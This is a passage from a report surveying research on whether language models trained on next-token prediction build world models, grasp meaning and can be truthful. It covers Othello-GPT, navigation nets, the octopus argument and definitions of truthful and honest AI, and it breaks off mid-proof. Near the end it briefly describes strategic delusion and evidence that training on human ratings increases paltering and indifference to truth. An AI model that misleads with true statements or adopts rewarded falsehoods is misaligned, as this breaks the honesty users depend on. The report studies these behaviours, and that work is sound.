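The test of continuations is strict, since a single mismatch among 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure. The detours provide stronger evidence against a world model. At each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one that still left a way to the destination. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the shortest-path network's share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 69%. (Describing this as blocking 1% of the streets is imprecise.) The network's training journeys average roughly 38 turns, so about a third of journeys of that length would meet a detour. The drop is about what one would expect if nearly all of those failed, which makes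 the network resemble the traveller who has memorised separate directions for each journey.

The researchers also tried to draw the street map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk network's journeys. The map contained streets whose directions contradicted their labels and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. When they added errors to correct journeys at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so occasional errors alone did not explain the strange streets.

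A probe could find the current corner in all three networks' vectors with at least 91% accuracy, but the shortest-path networks were bad at representing how the corners connect. A map requires both, so finding the current corner in a network's vectors isn't enough to show that the network has a map.

The two versions of Othello-GPT scored very differently on the same tests. When two openings led to the same board, the random-game version accepted the same continuations 98% of the time, and it kept making legal moves through almost any number of detours. The championship version scored 0% on the first test, and with 10% detours it completed only 5% of its games legally. Vafa and colleagues note that networks trained on random data recovered more structure in both domains. Random data includes positions that sensible players and drivers avoid, which would help a network learn what follows from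 them. But the random datasets were also far larger, with more than 170 times as many games for Othello, so the comparison does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

### Kepler without Newton

In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked what a network carries over from its training to a new task. Johannes Kepler could predict a planet's position from the shape of its orbit. Isaac Newton explained the orbit by a force that weakens with the square of the distance from the sun, and the same law applied to many other problems. The researchers trained a network to predict the next positions of planets in many simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits accurately, even in systems it had not seen.

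The researchers then trained the network further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point. Someone who had grasped Newton's law would need few examples to predict the other forces correctly. The network predicted them poorly, and the formula that best described its predictions made no physical sense. The formula also changed depending on which set of solar systems they used.

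They extended this idea into a general test. In Othello, for example, they gave every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained the network on a few of them, and looked at how it labelled the others. A network that organises games by board position should give the same label to two games that have reached the same board, and often different labels to games that have not. Instead, the networks tended to give boards the same label if they allowed the same next moves. Rofin and colleagues suggest this happens because squares that affect the next move receive a direct training signal and the others do not.

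A network could fail the orbit experiment's force test and still have a world model in the sense used here. Kepler predicted the positions of planets without knowing the force on them, and a network with a good representation of ellipses could do the same. The test may therefore be too strict, but this objection is weaker here because the shifting formulas suggest that the network had not settled on one consistent alternative to Newton.

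In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) re-examined the trained network and traced part of the failure to how its data was split into tokens. The original study had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals were no more closely related than any other two, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly. The best linear readout accounted for about 86% of the variation in the true coordinates, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. Newton's law depends on distance, so a network with such a poor map of space could hardly have found it.

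Liu and colleagues gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise to the training sequences so that small errors would not build up, and limited how many past positions it could use. With the first two changes and many past positions, the network fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. When it could use only the most recent positions, its vectors encoded Newtonian forces.

So the failure in 2025 did not come from a limit on what prediction can teach. But the repair relied on the researchers' knowledge that a planet's next position depends only on its last few. Nobody can give a model of general text such simple guidance about everything people write about. Such a model also receives its data as tokens and predicts from a long stretch of earlier text.

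### Consistency and the choice of what to predict

Two studies from 2026 examined whether a different training task would produce more coherent models. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) built artificial worlds in which a general rule connects many separate facts. In one of them, the actions "left" and "right" undo each other, so if "left" leads from state 2 to state 1, "right" must lead from 1 to 2. They trained networks on 95% of the transitions in worlds with 1,024 states and tested them on the other 5%, all of which followed from the rule and the training transitions.

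Networks that predicted each next state in turn learned the training facts but did no better than chance on the rest. This held for several network designs and every rule except the trivial one that two actions are identical. About 64% of their mistakes came from treating two different actions as the same. The researchers then hid the intermediate states, so the network saw a starting state and two actions and had to predict where they led. Average accuracy rose to 96% for three kinds of rule, including the one about left and right, but did not rise for rules under which repeating an action several times leads back to the start.

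The improvement was also smaller for facts that took more steps to infer. Networks trained on two-step paths were correct on 95% of the facts that followed directly from the training data, but on only 49% of those that required inferring another missing fact first. Training on four-step paths raised the 49% to 95%.

Detkov and Thomson repeated the experiment with pretrained language models of 270 million to 4 billion parameters, which they trained further on facts about 512 people with invented names. When the training sentences named every person in a chain, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", the models got about 1% of the facts withheld from training right. When the sentences left out the middle person ("Dana's parent's parent is Vera"), accuracy was 73% for grandparents and 45% for pairs such as predecessor and successor. The grandparent figure may overstate the models'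 ability to infer relationships, because a model could reach it by learning that "parent's parent" and "grandparent" mean the same. The models did not learn from either wording to infer children from parents, a harder task because a parent can have several children.

The models were predicting the next token in both conditions. The criticism that next-word prediction leaves a model's facts unconnected is right about the first wording but at least partly wrong about the second. The experiment tested facts learned in training, so it does not show how well a model connects facts in its prompt.

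In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to predict several tokens ahead instead of one. Their mathematical analysis, which simplifies how networks learn, implies that this makes the vectors for different histories more similar when those histories have the same future. A coherent map requires this similarity when two routes lead to the same corner. They tested the effect on artificial street networks by measuring how closely the vectors' directions matched, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For journeys with the same next position and the same goal, the similarity rose from 0.22 with one-token training to 0.32 with four-token training.

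The method can also teach a network illegal shortcuts, which Zhong and colleagues call structural hallucinations. Suppose the training data contains the paths A–C–E and B–D–E. Because C and D both lead to E, training the network to predict E two steps ahead also strengthens the step from A to D, which appears nowhere in the data. Zhong and colleagues reduce these hallucinations by also training the network to match its own later internal states. This raised the similarity to 0.38, which still leaves the vectors far from identical, and they report that journeys through Manhattan also became more robust.

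### Large models trained on general text

Most of the networks described so far learned one game, one city or one kind of orbit. The model behind a chatbot learns from text about nearly everything, and the evidence about its world models is of a different kind.

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models represent space and time. As Liu and colleagues describe the spatial finding, projecting the models' vectors onto a suitable plane produces a map of the world. The places on that map, unlike an Othello board, exist apart from any text, so the finding bears on Version 2 of the argument, which denies that models represent the world their words are about. But the evidence is limited, because finding a map in the vectors does not establish that the model uses it, and the taxi networks show that a model can encode a location without coherently representing how to get anywhere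 from it.

Large models can also solve a problem yet treat equivalent descriptions of it differently. Vafa and colleagues gave eight of them puzzles about three people in three seats. The statements "A is in seat 2" and "B is two seats away from C" allow the same arrangements, so any further statement that fits one must fit the other. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fixed the whole arrangement. But for pairs of equivalent sets of statements, it judged the possible continuations consistently in only 21% of cases. The best score, from Qwen 1.5 110B, was 53%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the result may not hold for newer ones.

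Chess is the critics' favourite example. In 2021 Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on lists of chess moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues say it predicted legal moves with high accuracy and appeared to keep track of the board. Rofin and colleagues count Adam Karvonen's 2024 chess-playing models among the networks that reconstruct the hidden variables behind their training data. Next-token prediction can therefore produce a model that plays legal chess.

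General-purpose chatbots did worse. In mid-2025 Marcus described a chess game in which ChatGPT tried to jump a queen over a knight, although it correctly explained, when he asked, that a queen cannot do this. At his request the computer scientist Mathieu Acher tested o3, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models. It tried an illegal capture with a pawn that was shielding its own king, and Acher got it to make illegal moves after as few as four moves. Marcus argues that the models get through the opening by repeating familiar sequences but make mistakes in the middle of the game, where positions are new, because they have no model of the board. He accepts Othello-GPT as the only solid case he has seen of a generative system that maintains and uses a full world model of even modest complexity.

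An illegal move, like other mistakes, can come from a faulty model of the board as well as from having no model. The championship version of Othello-GPT predicted illegal moves about 5% of the time, yet a probe could read the state of about 90% of the squares from its vectors.

Evidence about the models of 2026 is thin. In July the blogger jonathan (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, rated language models as barely at novice level, based on a benchmark called ChessBench. The accompanying summary, *ChessBench* (2026), which the chatbot Claude wrote, reports that only 8% of Claude Opus's moves were legal, rising to 73% when the model was given a list of the legal moves. The summary concludes that the model fails to keep track of the board. That may be part of the problem, but a player can pick a legal move from a list without tracking the board, so the 27% of moves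 that were still illegal must have had some other cause, perhaps a failure to follow the instructions or to write moves in the right format. If the figures are right, leading chatbots still made illegal moves in the summer of 2026, as Marcus had observed, but the figures don't establish whether his explanation is correct.

The queen's jump over the knight is easier to understand if the model uses different mechanisms to explain a rule and to choose a move. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that language models normally work this way. They compare a model to a jury whose members change each day and leave notes for the next day's jurors. Some notes are careful and others superficial, but the jury must still return a single verdict. On this view, a good answer on one task is weak evidence of competence at a related one, and a model that gives a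 bad answer may still contain a sound procedure that a worse one outweighed. Othello-GPT shows something similar on a small scale, since it represents the board but also uses shortcuts late in the game.

### The evidence by domain

| Domain | What the vectors encode | How coherent it is | Whether the output depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games (small model) | Nearly every square, and which discs just flipped | High: survives detours | Yes, by intervention |
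| Othello, championship games (small model) | About 90% of squares | Low: detours break it | Yes, at least in some positions |
| Manhattan, shortest paths (small model) | The current corner, in 91–92% of cases | Low: detours break it | Not established |
| Manhattan, random walks (small model) | The current corner, in 99% of cases | Mixed: survives most detours, but implies impossible streets | Not established |
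| Orbits as tokens (small model) | Rough positions | Low: no single law of force | Not established |
| Places (large models) | A map of the world | Not established | Not established by the map alone |
| Seating puzzles and chess (large models) | Not established | Low, on limited and mostly older evidence | Not established |

P1 is false as a claim about every system trained only to predict the next token. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games represents the discs, their colours and their changes, and uses these representations to choose its moves. A critic can still defend P1 for large models on particular subjects, but failures in chess and seating puzzles are weak evidence about whether a model has the capital of Turkey right. Defenders of language models cannot generalise freely either, because the strongest result in the table concerns a board of 64 squares that the training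 games covered thoroughly, and human writing covers its subjects much less evenly.

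## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

Othello-GPT represents discs and squares, but it does not understand the word "disc", because its training data contained no words. Having a world model is therefore different from understanding what words mean, so P2 needs separate evidence. Experts are split on P2. In a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half thought that text alone could give a model some real understanding of language.

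Part of the disagreement is over the word "meaning", which covers at least four things. Suppose a woman on an island sends a friend the message "There is a bear on the beach."

- Reference is the link between words and things. "Bear" picks out bears, and "the beach" picks out one particular beach.
- Truth conditions are the situations in which the sentence is true, here the ones with a bear on that beach.
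- Inference concerns what follows from the sentence. It entails that there is an animal on the beach, because the second claim is true in every situation in which the first is.
- Intention is what the woman is trying to get across. She is probably asking for help.

The truth conditions and the inferences are largely part of the sentence's conventional meaning, which the rules of English give it no matter who uses it. The plea for help is not part of that meaning, since the same sentence could open a children's story. A model might learn some of these four from text without learning the others.

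### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made the best-known argument for P2. Julian Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) traces the argument to a long exchange on Twitter in 2018. Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It is brilliant at spotting statistical patterns but has never seen anything on land. Over time it learns to predict B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

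The octopus handles small talk well. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, and the octopus can only produce the sort of reply B used to give to similar words, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon, and the octopus can't offer any useful help.

The argument has four premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language, ultimately what speakers use the expressions to convey.
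2. A language model receives only form, that is, marks, sounds or bytes.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information to recover the relation.
4. A system that has not recovered it will sooner or later give itself away in conversation.

The first three are meant to show that a language model cannot learn meaning, and the last is a prediction about how it will behave.

The prediction fit GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller told it about the bear and the sticks. Current chatbots, however, readily give sensible advice. Their success is weaker evidence against the argument than it seems, because they are assistant models, and Bender and Koller exempt any system whose training data pairs text with something more, such as photographs or reading-comprehension questions with marked answers. A modern model's training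 data also includes much more than two friends' messages, such as descriptions of coconuts and instructions for surviving bears.

Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text does not matter. People constantly say new things, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a system can learn a general procedure instead, as Othello-GPT did when it predicted the legal moves on boards that no game could have produced.

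They also consider programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages. They write that such programs would seem to contradict their conclusion if the programs became as good as those trained on matched translations. They then suggest that this result could instead mean that accurate translation may not require understanding. A defender of the octopus argument could say the same about any other task at which a program succeeds, but then the prediction would not support the argument, which would rest entirely on its first three premises.

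A language model receives only text, but it is less clear whether that text contains only form. Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java code on a public website, but no examples of programs running, and argue that it could not work out what a program does. Critics replied that public code is full of unit tests, short checks that specify what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller concede that a learner might get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

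The argument draws on the problem of grounding, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated in 1990 with a Chinese dictionary. Someone who knows no Chinese can look up a word, then the words in its definition, and so on, and find only more Chinese. As further evidence, Bender and Koller cite findings that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and that toddlers learn an object's name more readily when an adult is attending to the same object. These findings show how children learn, but a machine with millions of times more text could learn differently.

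Many assistant models now also train on images, which ground words like "dog" in something like perception but do much less to ground "prime number". So even if the octopus argument is sound, it applies more to some of the words these models use than to others.

### What assertions can teach

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, formalized the dispute over unit tests. Their learner can query whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always receives the correct answer. Real text provides less information, because it contains only what people happened to assert. The learner succeeds if it can represent each expression so that comparing two representations shows, for each context, whether the expressions have the same value there.

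If each expression has the same value in every context, the learner can always succeed. In a language of sums, for example, "2+6" is 8 wherever it occurs. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each equals "2+6", and records the position of the first that does. It records the same position for "4+4", because the search stops at the same string. The learner thus sorts every expression correctly by value without ever learning what the number eight is.

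The method can fail for expressions whose values change with context, such as pronouns and the variables in computer programs. A simplified version of the proof uses an invented word, "glim", which names either some whole number or infinity. Each text states a number and then says that this number is less than glim. The learner has to work out whether that statement is true in every text. Suppose the learner asks about various numbers, the largest of which is 1,000, and the answer is always "true". Glim could be infinity, which would make the statement true in every text. It could also be 1,001, which would give the same answers but make the statement false for 1,001 and every larger number. However many questions the learner asks, it can't rule out that glim is a number just above the largest one it asked about.

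So assertions do not in general let a learner recover meaning. But the proof sets a very high standard, because the learner must be right in infinitely many contexts. A person with eyes and hands could not identify glim from a finite number of comparisons either. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that their definition permits no errors, and note that the task becomes easy when the numbers have an upper limit. If the limit is a million, a learner that halves the range with each question needs about 20 questions. They also say that they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect a similar result there. The proof rules out a guarantee of perfect recovery from text, but leaves open the possibility of learning meaning from text about as well as people do.

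### How entailment could leave a trace

Inference is the most promising of the four for a system that sees only text, because people's knowledge of which statements follow from others affects what they write. For example, someone who has just written "I have two cats" is unlikely to add "I have a cat", because the reader already knows that, but someone who has written "I have a cat" might well mention a second one.

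Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, made this precise. They assume that writers say what they believe, try to be informative, and avoid wasting words. Let p(xy) be the probability that a text starts with sentence x followed by sentence y, and p(x·end) the probability that it consists of x alone. They prove that x entails y exactly when

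p(xy) / p(x·end) = p(yy) / p(y·end)

The left side measures how willing writers are to add y after x rather than stop, and the right side measures how willing they are to repeat y. If the two are equal, adding y after x is as pointless as repeating y, so x must already contain the information in y. This table gives invented numbers for the cats. Each entry is the number of writers who add the second sentence for every 1,000 who stop after the first.

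| First sentence | Adds "I have a cat" | Adds "I have two cats" |
|---|---|---|
| "I have two cats" | 1 | 1 |
| "I have a cat" | 1 | 20 |

The entries in the first column match, so having two cats entails having a cat. The entries in the second differ by a factor of 20, so having a cat doesn't entail having two. A program could work this out from the counts without knowing what a cat is. If a model predicted such writers' text perfectly, its probabilities would contain every entailment in the language.

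Counting sentences in real text would be impractical for all but very short sentences. For sentences of four words, Merrill and colleagues estimate that the test needs about ten billion sentences, roughly as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. For sentences of ten words, it needs ten million times as many. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but in 2022 they doubted that this would be enough. The formula depends on texts in which someone says the same thing twice, and these are so rare that errors in estimating their probability barely increase a model's training loss. In a later correction, they reported that the test can also misclassify a near-contradiction as an entailment, because people rarely write either kind of sentence pair.

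Two years later, *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using pairs of sentences that people had already labelled. The models' probabilities separated entailing pairs from the rest well above chance, though far from perfectly. Models that predicted text better generally did better on the main collections of sentence pairs too. But on these collections the models rated entailed sentences as unusually likely to follow, when under the theory they should be unusually unlikely. Sentences whose entailments depended on "and" and "or" fitted the original theory better.

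The likely reason is that people repeat themselves. Merrill and colleagues searched real texts for sentences that followed from the five before them. These made up 0.24% of sentences in Wikipedia and 1.88% in a collection of news articles, whereas writers who always avoided redundancy would produce fewer than one such sentence in 10,000. About 44% of the examples were plain repetition, such as a restaurant reviewer complaining of a lemon in his beer and then adding that it was a lemon, not an orange. Another 36% were summaries or conclusions, which are worth writing even though they follow from what came before.

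Entailment does leave a trace in real text, but in most of the cases tested it is not the trace the 2022 proof describes. How much of the trace reflects meaning is also open to question. An entailed sentence tends to share words and a topic with the sentence before it, so a system that only assigned higher probability to familiar words would also rate it as likely. The researchers compared their results with a baseline that used only the sentences' lengths, which does not rule out this explanation. The result for "and" and "or" is harder to explain this way, since familiar words should not make an entailed sentence less likely.

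Even a complete list of entailments would not determine the truth conditions of any sentence. If the words "cat" and "dog" were swapped throughout English, having two dogs would still entail having a dog. Text contains much more than entailments, including the fact that cats purr, so the swap would have to extend to "purr" and "bark", and then to everything connected with those words. Text can supply a great deal of information about which sentences are true or false together, but whether anything connects those sentences to actual cats is a question about reference.

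### Reference without contact

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that reference requires much less contact with the world than the octopus argument suggests. They compare two ways of producing the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants crawling over sand happen to trace the letters. In the other, a student named Luke texts the sentence after reading the claim in a very short article, where he first heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Kurt Gödel proved the theorem, so Luke's claim is false, but it is still about Peano, whereas the ants' marks aren't about anyone.

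Externalism, a view that goes back to the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, holds that people can use a word to refer to something even if they can't identify it. For example, Luke has never met Peano and could not tell him from Gödel, and the one substantive thing he believes about Peano is actually true of Gödel. When Luke says "Peano", he still refers to Peano, because he got the name from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano himself. Putnam's examples include people who can't tell an elm from a beech but are still wrong when they point at an elm and call it a beech.

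The text that a language model trains on has the same kind of history. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore argue that premise 2 of the octopus argument is misleading, because the model receives words that people have used for things, and a word can keep its link to a thing even if its user has no access to that link. In this report's terms, causal history is a kind of grounding that text already has.

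"Do Language Models' Words Refer?" does not claim to prove that a model's words refer. That depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the words, as Luke does and the ants do not. To make membership without physical contact more plausible, the paper describes Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brain. If Izzy learned to converse normally, most people would accept that he could refer to Peano. The example is a persuasive argument that membership doesn't require physical contact with the world, but Izzy also has a human mind, and a sceptic can say that this makes him a member.

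### The argument from intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models lack such intentions.

Their main example is a woman, Sita, who sees a baseball bat caught in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is. Most people would judge her statement false, even though it would be true if "bat" meant the sports equipment, so her intention must have determined which meaning the word had. They extend the point from ambiguous words to all words. A string of sounds could belong to any number of possible languages, and something about the speaker has to determine which one is in use. If Sita says there is something in the boot, her intention determines whether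 she is speaking British English, in which "boot" can mean a car's storage space, or Canadian English, in which it means footwear.

These intentions need not be conscious. Sita implicitly intends to talk about the animal if her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model cannot have even implicit intentions, for several reasons. It receives numbered tokens, many of them fragments of words, and the same number stands for both kinds of bat. Its training rewards it only for predicting tokens. And because its output is partly random, it may answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next.

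The point about the two bats is weak. The token "bat" starts with the same vector whatever its sense, but after self-attention its vector in a passage about caves can differ from its vector in a passage about baseball. An output without such context might remain indeterminate, but that would not make every output meaningless.

Their definitions are also more compatible with language models having implicit attitudes than they acknowledge. They define an implicit belief as a set of internal units that correspond to things and vary with those things' properties, and an implicit intention as a connection from such representations to behaviour. Probes and interventions test for roughly these structures. Researchers would then have to look inside a model to determine whether it has implicit attitudes, because facts about its training could not settle the question in advance.

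Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a further argument that does not depend on these details. Suppose people spoke English*, a language with the same sentences as English but a very different interpretation, and wrote exactly the same texts. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same connection strengths and produce the same output. So nothing inside the model could determine which language it was using. An externalist can accept this and reply that the same is true of people. In another of Putnam's thought experiments, the inhabitants of a distant planet are just like us, but the clear liquid in their lakes has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knows any chemistry, nothing that either population believes about its liquid distinguishes the two, yet their word "water" refers to a different substance from ours.

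Externalists still have to explain what makes someone a user of a word. Kripke held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people they got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark lacks that intention, and so breaks the chain linking the name to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a minimal intention like this may be necessary and leave open whether language models can have it. The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, and neither has an argument that settles the question.

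Text helps a model more with recognising intentions than with having them. A model can better predict the reply to "Could you open the window?" if it treats the question as a request. A network can also pick up a writer's attitude from text alone. In a simple case, one unit in the review network tracked whether a customer was pleased.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also concede that a chatbot's answers can be very useful. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat is a mammal with the ability to fly. On their view, "bat" in that answer strictly means nothing. The reader assumes that it means the animal, because the answer is relevant only then, and comes away with a true belief. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning readers supply this way "ersatz meaning".

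Their conclusion therefore fits poorly with the claim that language models cannot be truthful. A meaningless string is neither true nor false, so a system that produced only meaningless strings would be truthful in the trivial sense that it never stated a falsehood. The critics' complaint is that a chatbot's answers are often false as people read them. Ersatz meaning is enough for that complaint, and a researcher can count how often the answers are true under their ordinary interpretation without deciding whether the model means anything.

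### Meaning as role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the idea that reference determines meaning, which they say the octopus argument takes for granted. They hold that a concept's meaning depends on its conceptual role, which is how it relates to other concepts. For example, nobody has seen a prime number, and grasping the idea is largely a matter of knowing how it relates to ideas such as division and factors. Text is full of such connections. Piantadosi and Hill claim only that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning. They add that nobody can work out the meanings in a model from its design, training data or objective, because conceptual roles are relations among the model's internal states, and someone has to examine those states.

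Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a pattern of relations can fit too many things. For example, one may infer a conjunction from two statements, and either statement from the conjunction. An electrical circuit whose lamp lights only when both switches are on has the same structure, but the lamp does not mean "and". The objection works well against a single word considered alone, but in a language model the word is connected to many thousands of others, and it is much harder to think of a circuit with that structure. Still, even a rich pattern only reduces the number of possible interpretations, and for words like "water" most philosophers would also want some link to the substance itself.

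A model's grasp of roles may also be patchy. Queloz and Beckmann, who discuss understanding a subject, such as a disease, rather than the meaning of words, observe that people's abilities tend to come together. A doctor who can explain a disease can usually also predict its course and say what would happen if she changed the treatment, so it is reasonable to infer one ability from another. That inference is risky with a language model, because its mechanisms are more separate. They propose asking whether the model contains a sound mechanism for the task, whether it reliably uses that mechanism at the right time, and whether the mechanism controls the answer, rather than asking whether the model understands.

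A model might draw all the right inferences from the word "beech" and still be unable to pick out a beech in a photograph, much like Putnam's city-dwellers. A single verdict on P2 would also hide this difference between drawing inferences from a word and recognizing what it refers to.

### What the arguments about truth and bias need

P3 is the claim that truthfulness requires a world model, a grasp of meaning, or both. The part about meaning is more or less plausible depending on which of the four someone has in mind.

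The system's own intentions matter least. Honesty requires them, since an honest speaker has to mean to say what it believes, but a tide table has no intentions and can still avoid falsehoods. Sentences need truth conditions to be true or false, but these can come from the history of the words or the interpretation of readers, neither of which has to be inside the machine.

Reference matters only in some cases. A system can name the capital of Turkey without being able to recognise Ankara from the air. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye, making a different point, describe a chatbot that tells a customer named Muhammad his credit score. Millions of people have that name, so the chatbot will state a falsehood unless something connects the name to the right customer's record. That connection can come from a database but not from the history of the word.

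A system that answers new questions needs a grasp of inference more than any other part of meaning. It has to infer that if Ankara is the capital, Istanbul is not, and that a person born in 1950 was not alive in 1940. Inference is also the part of meaning that can best be learned from text. Some critics defend P2 with the octopus, which lacks reference and intention, and then defend P3 with chatbots that contradict themselves, which is a failure of inference. They have changed the sense of "meaning" partway through the argument.

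Understanding what sentences mean does not make a system truthful. Someone can understand the sentence "Istanbul is the capital of Turkey" perfectly and still wrongly believe it. Knowing what would make a sentence true is different from knowing that it is true, and Adam Bouyamourn's proof about language models concerns the second kind of knowledge.

The argument about bias depends on different aspects of meaning. A program that ranks job applicants can mark women down without intending anything, and its lack of intentions does not help the people it harms. A system sometimes needs to recognise other people's intentions, because a sentence that contains a slur may be an insult or a report of one. Inference also matters, because a system should be able to tell that "nurse" does not entail "woman", however often the two words occur together. Text offers some evidence of this, since writers mention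 male nurses without any sign of contradiction. But a system that understood the word "nurse" perfectly could still guess that a particular nurse is a woman, because most nurses are. The word's meaning does not determine whether the system should act on that guess.

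## What truthfulness is, and why prediction may not secure it

A sentence is true if things are as it describes them, no matter who produces it or why. P3 is a claim about truthful systems, and one true sentence is weak evidence that the system that produced it is truthful.

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define three properties of a system by what must hold for every sentence S:

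- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is also truthful, because it believes whatever it states and its beliefs are true. Honesty alone is not enough, because a teacher who sincerely tells her class that Istanbul is the capital of Turkey has still stated a falsehood. A liar who has his facts wrong can tell the truth while trying to deceive.

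Anyone who makes many statements will make some mistakes, so in practice Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods and especially avoids negligent ones. A falsehood is negligent if an AI system of its time could have recognised that it was unacceptably likely to be false. They think a rule requiring only honesty would not be enough. Enforcing it would require finding out what a machine believes, which may be impossible for many designs. And if training rewards a system for stating some falsehood, the system can obey the rule by coming to believe the falsehood, which they call strategic delusion.

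Suppose that someone taught a parrot in 1995 to say "The capital of Kazakhstan is Almaty." This was true until the government moved in 1997. By the definition above, the parrot was truthful for those two years, because its only statement was true. Honesty hardly applies to it, since it has no beliefs about Kazakhstan. Evans and colleagues point out that a system that never states anything also meets the definition, so they want developers to pursue a second aim, which is that the system should state truths when people ask for them. The parrot fails at this because it gives the same answer to every question. It also kept saying "Almaty" after the move. A tide table is different, because its publishers calculate each year's edition from measurements of the sea.

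A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. When a calibrated weather forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) notes that a forecaster who announces the yearly average every day is also calibrated, so calibration requires little knowledge. A calibrated system can also be wrong often. A doctor who gets four diagnoses in ten wrong is calibrated if she says each time that she is 60% sure. Evans and colleagues include calibration in what they call broad truthfulness, along with being informative and not using true statements to mislead.

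### Indifference to truth

In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described bullshitting as a fault that a speaker can have even if everything he says is true. The bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is, whereas a liar pays attention to it because he wants to hide it. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt as writing that bullshit "need not be false" and that the bullshitter deceives people about "his enterprise". He seems to be informing them but is doing something else, such as trying to impress them.

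Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, apply this idea to chatbots. They distinguish hard bullshit, in which the speaker intends to mislead the audience about his motives, from soft bullshit, which is indifference to truth without a hidden agenda. They argue that chatbots clearly produce at least one of the two, because they "cannot themselves be concerned with truth" and people designed them to produce text that merely looks like an attempt to state facts.

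The parrot is indifferent to truth in this sense, unlike the mistaken teacher, who cares about getting the capital right. But a tide table is also indifferent to truth, and it is still truthful. Indifference would rule out truthfulness only if it meant that the system's answers do not depend on what is true, and Hicks et al.'s point about concern does not establish that.

Fisher (2024) replied in the same journal with *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*. She holds that a language model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. She argues that models can do this but need not, given suitable guardrails, and that whether one does depends on how that model is made, just as it depends on the individual among people. This makes the charge an empirical question about each model. Her account also allows that a guardrail could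 fail, for example by favouring pleasing answers over true ones.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some evidence for that worry. It introduces an index of a model's indifference to truth and reports that training on human ratings correlates with more indifference and with more paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. A system that palters can be truthful by the narrow definition but not by the broad one.

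*ChatGPT is not bullshit*, in Times Higher Education, raises a different objection, that Frankfurt's project was moral and that the charge rests on a misunderstanding of both his philosophy and the technology. If that is right, "bullshit" is the wrong word for what chatbots do, but it would still matter whether their answers depend on the facts. Three arguments about prediction bear on this question.

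### Truth values that training never observes

Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, offers a proof that language models are not factual, by which he means that not everything they state is guaranteed to be true. Let R(x) be the state of affairs that a sentence x describes. Let V be a function that assigns 1 to every state of affairs that obtains and 0 to every other. Each V is one way the world might be, and V₀ is the way it actually is. Given training text C and a prompt P, the model outputs the sentence it rates as most probable:

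ŷ = argmax f̂(x | C, P)

The proof then takes three steps.

1. Choose two ways the world might be, V₁ and V₂, such that ŷ is true in the first and false in the second: V₁[R(ŷ)] = 1 and V₂[R(ŷ)] = 0.
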